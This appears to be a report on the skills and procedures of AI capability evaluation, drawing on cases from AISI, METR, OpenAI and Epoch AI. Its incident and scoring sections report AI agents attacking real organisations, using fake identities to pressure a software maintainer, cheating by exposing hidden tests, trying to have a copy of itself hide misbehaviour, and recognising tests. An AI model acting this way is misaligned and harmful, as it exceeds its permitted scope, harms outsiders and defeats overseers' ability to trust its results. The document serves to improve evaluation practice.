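| Confirm that the test environment is isolated, and record the model's version and settings | Sandboxes and access controls | Comparing a configuration with the approved copy | Yes |
| Put every question to the model the planned number of times and save the transcripts | The testing software and its common faults | Recognising failed runs and repeating them | Yes |
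| Mark the answers | The marking guide and the biology behind it | Marking consistently with a second marker | Mostly |
| Choose questions that represent the dangerous ability | How someone would go about causing this harm | Separating essential steps from ones that are merely hard | No |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Prompts, tools and extra training | Judging when more effort would stop helping | No |
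| Judge whether the model held back | Signs that a model has recognised a test | Telling inability from unwillingness | No |
| Report the result and its limits | What the reader has to decide | Explaining how far the result applies outside the test | Partly |

A technician could learn the first two tasks from a manual, and a supervisor could check the work. Marking is nearly as easy to teach if the answers are short and the guide is good. Marking gets harder when the model proposes a fix the guide doesn't cover, and then a biologist has to decide whether it would work.

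It is hard to write instructions for elicitation because nobody has a good rule for when to stop. Imagine that the model answers 14 of the 40 questions correctly with a plain prompt. The evaluators then give it a tool for searching scientific papers and let it try each question several times, and it gets 23. Another week of work might raise the score to 30 or change nothing. A manual could prevent lazy testing by requiring a minimum, such as three prompts and two sets of tools, but evaluators who met that minimum still wouldn't know whether 23 was close to the most the model can do.

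The choice of questions has a similar problem. Even if all 40 are difficult and a biologist approves each one, they might leave out an attacker's real obstacle, such as obtaining materials or working carefully by hand. A high score would then exaggerate the danger. Questions drawn mostly from published textbooks could understate it if the model could help most with problems that textbooks don't discuss.

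Parts of the report can follow a template that requires the model's version, the number of attempts, the tools, the failed runs and the raw scores. Any competent evaluator could fill these in. But the reader mainly wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and answering that depends on the three tasks in the table that have no agreed procedure.

All seven tasks are about equally easy to write as statements, which is a weakness of the format. NIST tries to remove vague statements, and in its last two releases it deleted "Skill in developing technical reports" and "Skill in allocating resources" as overly broad. But the list for another competency area, on cyber resiliency, included "Skill in making decisions under conditions of uncertainty" when CISA published it from version 2.0.0. Most employers would want this skill, but an examiner couldn't use the statement to decide who has it. The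 Defense Department's role likewise includes the "ability to translate data and test results into evaluative conclusions", a single line that covers nearly all the research judgment in an evaluation.

A framework for AI safety could avoid this by including the last column of the table, which would list the agreed procedure for each statement or show that none exists. Training providers could then teach and test the tasks that have a procedure, employers would know that the others still need an experienced researcher, and the framework's editors could change an entry when the science improved. NIST already publishes updates several months apart, so regular revisions would be realistic.

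### Eight categories of AI security talent

The Institute for Law & AI took a different approach in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, its November 2025 report on how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. An appendix sorts specialists into eight categories. Three are close to existing security work: adversarial defence, application-layer security, and data integrity and forensics. Three more are mainly about how AI systems behave: model evaluation and red-teaming, multi-agent interactions and safety, and foundational research with safety engineering. Engineering and hardware implementation could belong with either group, and so could systems safety and risk governance.

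This typology is broader than NIST's current description of AI Security. The institute behind it wants experts who can respond to attacks, such as model theft, and to accidents, including misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It also makes evaluation and red-teaming a specialism, while NIST has no AI work role for either.

But the categories describe people by their expertise and do not break the work into tasks. Someone who has designed new tests for deception and someone who has run other people's tests for two years could both count as specialists in model evaluation. An official seeking help in a crisis would need to know which kind of experience a specialist had. Evaluators and red-teamers also share a category, although a good red-teamer may have no experience of estimating how often a failure happens.

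The institute offers the typology as a starting point for a shared vocabulary, so that agencies can list the AI security experts they already employ. It recommends recording each person's security clearance, training and knowledge of neighbouring fields such as biology. Eight categories are probably more practical for such a list than hundreds of statements. But the categories are a poor basis for choosing between candidates, which matters because federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge such people themselves, according to the same report. An agency could use the categories to find candidates and then assess them with tasks like the seven in the table.

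### Do employers hire by the framework?

In the 2020 revision, NIST said it wanted the framework to help employers "identify, recruit, develop, and retain cybersecurity talent". The framework is widely used, if labelling courses and certificates counts as use. NIST's *NICE Framework* page links to documents that match work roles with industry certifications, occupation codes and one publisher's textbooks, and offers translations into five languages. This is good evidence that people who sell training find the framework useful, but there seems to be little public evidence on how many private employers use it to choose whom to hire.

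Federal agencies must use the framework to code each cyber position by work role. Incident Response, for example, is 531. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the codes with written job descriptions for 120 IT positions at six agencies and found that 63 did not match, according to its report *Cyber Workforce* (2025). It also found that 22 agencies had probably given the wrong kind of code to 15,779 positions, about 19% of those in the main IT management series. The agencies have since carried out all of GAO's recommendations on the codes.

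The newer findings are not much better. Of the 23 civilian agencies GAO examined, 17 had no standard procedure for identifying cyber employees, 19 had no documented process for checking their data, and 22 had partial data or none on their contractors. The agencies reported at least 63,934 federal cyber staff at a cost of $9.3 billion a year, and 4,151 contractors at $5.2 billion. That is about $145,000 for each employee and $1.25 million for each contractor, so the agencies have almost certainly missed most of the contractors. GAO calls the figures incomplete and unreliable, though it asked only for data that central offices had readily available, and some of the bureaus below them may keep better records.

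Even if agencies coded every job correctly, the codes would show only that the jobs had been labelled. Testing whether the framework improves hiring would require comparing people hired with it and without it, which neither NIST nor the agencies seem to have done. In 2023 GAO assessed the NICE programme against nine good practices for measuring performance. NIST fully followed one of them, and by June 2025 it had not carried out any of GAO's eight recommendations. Most agencies had not evaluated their own schemes for hiring, training and keeping cyber staff either.

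The Defense Department probably comes closest to hiring by a framework, since its qualification rules apply to specific work roles. Elsewhere, the strongest case for the NICE Framework is that it gives employers and teachers a shared vocabulary for describing work. A safety institute with a few dozen evaluators can get much of this benefit by having them write down what they did on their last three evaluations and mark the steps a new colleague could have done from the notes.

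## A safety-institute test: the UK institute's simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about one of its tests, "The Last Ones", for outsiders to sort the steps in this way. In the test, an AI model has to attack a simulated company network and steal data from it. Security teams have long trained people on such networks, called cyber ranges, so the obvious candidates for the work are range operators, who set up these networks and keep them running. They could do much of the work from written instructions, but less of it at the stages that determine what the result means.

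### Building the network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an attack in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The model starts with access to the network and has to find the machines, steal credentials and move from one machine to the next until it can copy data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

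The security company SpecterOps helped AISI design and build its ranges, and the company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes AISI's thanks for the work. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios with hosting, which suggests that building a network to a given design is already routine.

Choosing the design takes more judgment. The Last Ones has no defenders, and setting off alarms doesn't count against a model. That was a sensible way to start when no model could finish the range, but AISI soon needed something harder. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

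Careful checking matters even when experts design the range. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, helped review Zero Energy's security design, but a network misconfiguration still gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A range operator could compare the finished network with its approved design, a task much like the sandbox check.

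### Estimating the human time

AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute gets such numbers for a separate set of narrower tasks. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, and none of the tasks in the set takes more than 12 hours.

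An operator could run the timing sessions by giving each expert the same brief and tools and recording when they reach each milestone. Someone else would have to decide whom to time and how to count people who give up. For example, if six of ten experts finished in an average of 20 hours and the other four quit after 30, reporting 20 hours would make the attack look easier than it is.

The score doesn't depend on this estimate. If a model finishes three attempts in ten, that result is the same whether a person would need 10 hours or 40. AISI also leaves its ranges out when it calculates how fast models are improving, because it had only two as of May 2026.

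### Setting the model up to do its best

The model works through an agent, software that lets it run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. AISI used a standard design with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the transcript grew too long, the software condensed its earlier parts. AISI has normally switched off the developer's misuse filters in its cyber tests. An operator could copy all these settings from a configuration file.

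The token limit is harder to choose. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so its score probably understates what it could do with a higher limit. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its narrower tasks, because without that limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle. A high limit is better for testing what an attacker could achieve, and a low one is better for comparing new models with older ones. An operator can apply either limit once somebody has decided which question the test should answer.

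Some instructions for this stage already exist, including a structured protocol for elicitation experiments that AISI published in July 2025.

### Running the attempts and checking the logs

Starting ten attempts, restoring the network between them and saving the transcripts is ordinary range work, but the instructions need a rule about failed attempts. If the software crashes after six hours, the operator should repeat the attempt, but the attempt should count if the model ends it early. Without this rule, an evaluator could raise the score, perhaps unintentionally, by repeating disappointing attempts.

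Checking the logs is important because a recorded success may not be real. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Software can flag attempts where a model touched a machine outside the exercise, and an operator could confirm these cases against a list.

Deciding what to do is harder when a model finds a weakness the designers did not know about. If the test is supposed to measure the 32 planned steps, the model has skipped part of it. But a real attacker would use the same shortcut, so throwing out the attempt could hide a dangerous ability. Zero Energy makes this decision harder still because it has no planned route to compare the attempt against.

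### Scoring and reporting

An operator could also do most of the scoring, since the model either reached a milestone or didn't. AISI reported these results for The Last Ones:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Finished attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | – |
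| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and developers often produce several before and after a release.

Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at finishing the attack when things went well, and its three finished attempts raise its average. If those count as 32 steps each, the other seven averaged only about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average.

Writing the report is the stage least suited to an operator working alone, because someone has to work out what the result means. In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Without that explanation, the score might have reassured a power company. In May the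 newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI was similarly careful in interpreting the results of The Last Ones. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Did the newer checkpoint do better?

One version finished six attempts and the other finished three. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally capable.

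The two versions made 20 attempts between them and finished nine. If they were equally capable, it would be a matter of luck which version the nine successes belonged to. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 attempts into two groups of ten. In 116,424 of them, one group gets four successes and the other gets five. The remaining 68,332 produce a split of three and six or something more uneven, in either direction. The two-sided result is therefore

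p = 68,332 / 184,756 ≈ 0.37

Luck alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. These runs alone can't establish whether the newer checkpoint is better, because ten attempts each are too few to detect anything but a huge difference. The newer checkpoint would have had to finish nine of its ten attempts for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 30 attempts each and the same success rates, the p-value would have been about 0.04.

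Other evidence does suggest a real improvement. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the later one was much better at developing exploits (working ways to use a weakness). Many of the first benchmarks could not show this because both models were already near the maximum score.

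A technician could do the Fisher calculation from written instructions, and could work out the number of attempts in advance if someone specified the smallest difference worth detecting. AISI has released a tool for a similar purpose, optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. More attempts may not be very expensive. The median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 30 attempts at that price would cost about $5,000.

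### What the institutes already share

Much of the routine is now in public software. AISI released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, in April 2024. AISI has since added a toolkit for sandboxes, a step-by-step guide to analysing transcripts, and an Engineering Playbook that includes parts of the software it uses for its own tests. Transect, released in autumn 2026, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. These tools are probably more useful to a new technician than a competency framework, because they contain the actual procedure.

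National institutes also work on common methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July. In a 2025 joint exercise on testing agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. Because agent testing was so new, the organisers were more interested in problems with the testing methods than in the models' scores. A year later the UK and US institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed US models.

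These exercises have not produced a standard test. Raconteur, a business publication, reported that the institutes' methods were not standardised and that developers objected to differences between the UK and US approaches. Even if two institutes both used the same software, Inspect, they could get quite different scores by setting different token limits.

Evaluators don't even have a settled way to compare scores from different ranges. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, proposes a way to score attacks with many stages, but the scheme is only at version 0.5. In October AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wanted to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards. An exam could realistically cover running Inspect today, but evaluators would need to agree more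 before it could cover choosing the right token limit.

### When tests reached real people and organisations

In July 2026 AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten attempts in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

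Nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts were involved, or about 21%, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the attempts were not independent.

No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some attempts, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits, but some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

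Other evaluations reached outside systems by accident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, as Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment had left a connection open. OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website that it took for part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured evaluations, the subject of a report by Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. (OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in the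 same month was a separate and more serious case.)

Penetration testers have always had to avoid attacking the wrong systems, and four of their habits address these failures fairly directly.

| Habit | Failure in 2026 | Instruction for an AI test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written scope: the client lists the systems and methods that testers may use. | AISI set no explicit limits on what agents could do online. | List the permitted addresses, forbid contact with outsiders, and confirm that the task has a solution within these limits. |
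| Authorisation: the owner of each system gives permission for a stated period. | AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not review this decision quickly enough. | Have a named person approve internet access again for every new model. |
| Isolation: testers keep dangerous tools and practice targets away from other systems. | Irregular's environment had a connection that the prompts said did not exist. | Block outside connections by default, and try to reach the internet from inside before every batch of runs. |
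| Stop rules: testers agree in advance when to halt and whom to call. | AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. | Halt any run that contacts an unlisted address, and keep someone on call. |

AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the agents' behaviour had begun on 25 July, so a live monitor could have caught it up to three days earlier.

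A range operator could follow every instruction in the last column. Isolation probably matters most, because a written scope only works if the tester obeys it. Human testers who realise they are on a stranger's system would normally stop and call the client. Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and continued, while Mythos 5 did so at first but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Only the newest, a research prototype, stopped on its own, after going further than Anthropic wanted.

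Training better operators at each laboratory would not have been enough, because Irregular supplied the faulty environment. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that, according to OpenAI, related incidents in the same environment had involved other laboratories. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers, which is a good argument for accrediting companies that run test environments and having inspectors try to reach the internet from inside them.

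AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was able to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The institute and Anthropic still disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), one explanation is improved training and the other is that the models were aware of being tested. An operator can run the next test safely without knowing which is right, because blocking a connection works either way. But a researcher has to find out before anyone can treat the better behaviour as evidence that the newer models are safer outside tests.

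## Scoring an evaluation: METR's three answers for one model

Scoring was one of the easier stages of AISI's network test, but it can be the hardest stage of other evaluations. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, got three very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs and didn't trust any of them.

### How the time horizon works

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. "Length" means how long the task takes a skilled person, so it reflects the task's difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

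Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, or their own estimate for the 21 tasks without any. They then had each model try every task about eight times and fitted this curve to its results:

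P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

P is the predicted chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer, log is the natural logarithm, and exp(x) means e to the power x. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and P is one half.

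Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. For a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success and a task that takes a person eight hours, log 2 − log 8 is −1.39, and multiplying by 0.86 gives −1.19. The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.19)), or about 23%.

Much of this work is operational. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current routine. Staff launch six runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all, restart the ones that break, and check the results for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

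The human times are less reliable because they leave out everyone who gave up. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more dependable than any single model's horizon.

It is also unclear how well these times apply to ordinary work. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks.

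### One set of runs, three scores

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

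The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs. The last column below uses the formula to predict Sol's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person a 40-hour week. It assumes β = 0.86 in every row, although the fitted value would vary.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance on a 40-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 25% |
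| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 62% |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | At least 84% |

METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the second and third scores. The interval around the first also extends well past that limit. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest score would put it far ahead of both.

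A model's score on a single task can depend on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes six attempts, of which two succeed honestly, one fails honestly and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts cheating as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts, and 83% if METR counts cheating as success.

METR followed its written procedure for this and got 11.3 hours, but still did not consider the result a robust measurement. Each way of scoring a cheating run involves a guess about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the run as a failure is right if the model could not have solved the task honestly, but a model skilled enough to extract hidden source code may well have been able to. Counting it as a success is right only if finding the bug takes the same ability as doing the task. Discarding the run is safe if the remaining runs are similar,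 but here they were not, because METR would have had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

A researcher cannot tell from the logs what the model would have done without the shortcut. They could get better evidence by fixing the bug and rerunning the task, or by explicitly forbidding the shortcut. That takes more time, and the model might find another bug.

Someone also has to decide which runs involve cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Stealing an answer is easy to classify, but whether a clever strategy breaks the rules of a task can depend on a few words in the instructions. METR believes the wording also influences how often models cheat.

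METR still assessed the risk, judging that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. This seems reasonable, but nobody could have reached that judgment by applying the scoring rule.

### Could a standard fix the rule?

A standard could require every tester to count cheating as failure. This would stop testers from choosing whichever score they liked, and two technicians who agreed on the flagged runs would always get the same horizon. It would probably be good enough for a table comparing models that rarely cheat.

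But models differ widely in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. If two models are equally capable, counting cheating as failure gives the one that cheats more a shorter horizon. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions for any model whose horizon passes a certain length. The more dishonest model would then reach that threshold later, when it should reach it sooner.

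Counting cheating as success avoids this, but it treats exploiting a bug in the test as evidence of ability. A standard could also specify the instructions given to the model, since one of CheatBench's researchers told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. The score would then describe how the model performs under those instructions, but a user might give it different ones.

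A more useful standard would require testers to report all three scores and the number of flagged runs. If the highest score was more than, for example, twice the lowest, the standard could also forbid anyone to quote a horizon until a senior researcher had investigated. A technician could easily apply this rule. Sol's highest score is more than 20 times its lowest, so a technician would have referred it to a researcher immediately. The standard would save researchers time on easy cases, but the difficult cases may often be the strongest models, where a wrong score matters most.

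### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a different problem. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

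METR found this partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer bad actions could therefore be good or bad news, and METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot show which. Finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

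An evaluator can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. Suppose a model takes 20 harmful actions in 1,000 runs, none of them in the 400 runs where it mentions being tested. The rate of harmful actions is 2% overall and 3.3% in the other 600 runs. If the model recognised the test in 200 of those 600 runs without mentioning it, and behaved well in all 200, the rate when it believes the situation is real would be 5%. A technician can calculate the first two figures but not the third, because nobody knows how often the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

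Telling the model that it is being tested is a partial solution for tests of ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, told their agents exactly how reviewers would grade them. They wrote that hiding a test from capable models is becoming less feasible, and that openness let them state the task precisely enough to get the agents' best work. This doesn't help with tests of behaviour, because a model that knows the examiner is looking for theft can choose not to steal during the test.

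After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the company acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help if the earlier audits missed the behaviour only because they never put the models in such a situation, but they will help less if future models recognise the exercise. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

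### Finding broken questions

Instructions for checking a benchmark's questions for errors are much easier to write. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. An engineer can check whether each problem's tests require anything that its description leaves out. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used any other name failed.

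OpenAI's reviewers and Epoch AI have found surprisingly high error rates in three leading benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What reviewers checked | Errors they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a strong model often failed them | 59.4% of those checked |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, flagged by software | 27.4% of all tasks according to AI agents and a researcher, 34.1% according to engineers |
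| FrontierMath | The whole set of advanced mathematics problems | 42% of problems |

The first figure covers only the problems OpenAI picked because they looked suspicious, not all of SWE-bench Verified. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the full set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each selected problem. They found these faults even though three experts had approved every problem when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the solutions or problem descriptions from memory.

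OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Yet the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. Even if every task they failed was broken, they must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and cheating others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

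In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a new version in June, after people had checked the set. The changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems.

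This work nearly passes the same-instructions test. OpenAI's engineers and AI agents agreed on the type of fault in only 74% of cases, and the engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to complain that a test let incomplete fixes through. But reviewers can usually settle such a dispute by running a correct fix that the tests reject or a bad fix that the tests accept. No similar demonstration would settle how to count Sol's cheating. A certifying body could therefore examine benchmark reviewers today by planting faults in a set of problems.

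### Which work AI takes over first

OpenAI's AI agents already do a large part of this checking, which suggests that AI may take over the operational work and leave research judgment to people. The study by Kirgis and colleagues mostly supports this. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One paper, written partly by AISI staff, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt.

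The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. They did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the study's 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak experiments, and left more than half their model budget unspent. One agent tried a few possible signals, found none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the researchers repeated one of the experiments.

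Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The agents also broke some simple written rules, such as the conference's nine-page limit, so they weren't reliable at every operational task either.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner got a very different result with the same model in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, out of small language models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90% would close three quarters of the gap.

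The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours, and the methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and on those the agents' best method beat the best human one. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

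The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, people usually leave the choice of a promising training method to experienced researchers.

Scoring probably explains the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues' agents received a numerical score after each attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment answered the question. AI may therefore take over some tasks that now require an expert before simpler ones, if the expert tasks have a quick and trustworthy score.

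People still had to make that score trustworthy. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks, manually inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate before accepting it. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent repeated the same method to try for a lucky result. The researchers also checked that training did not ruin the models' general abilities. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance. Someone had to decide that this was good enough.

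Designing an evaluation rarely comes with such a score, and AI still seems bad at it. METR asked models to invent new evaluations for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. AI may get better at this, since the same article mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

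For now, an evaluation team can reasonably have agents check transcripts and benchmark questions first, as OpenAI and METR do, and have people make the final decision on whatever the agents flag. Technicians would then spend less time running tests and more time checking the agents' work. They would also need to sample questions the agents passed, because OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the tasks its software had flagged, and nobody knows how many faults the software missed.

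## Red-teaming: accredited attack tests at banks and AI red teams

Red-teamers depend less on a trustworthy score than evaluators do, because one successful attack can prove that a weakness exists. In some industries their work is also unusually formal. Under CBEST, a scheme run by UK financial regulators, accredited companies attack the live systems of banks and other important financial firms. Strict rules cover who may attack, who may know about the attack and when to stop, but the testers still have to work out how to get in.

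### Attacking a bank by agreement

UK regulators have used CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes it as a guiding framework rather than a detailed methodology. A bank takes part at its regulator's request, voluntarily, or because it has had an incident. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives an average length of 9 to 12 months.

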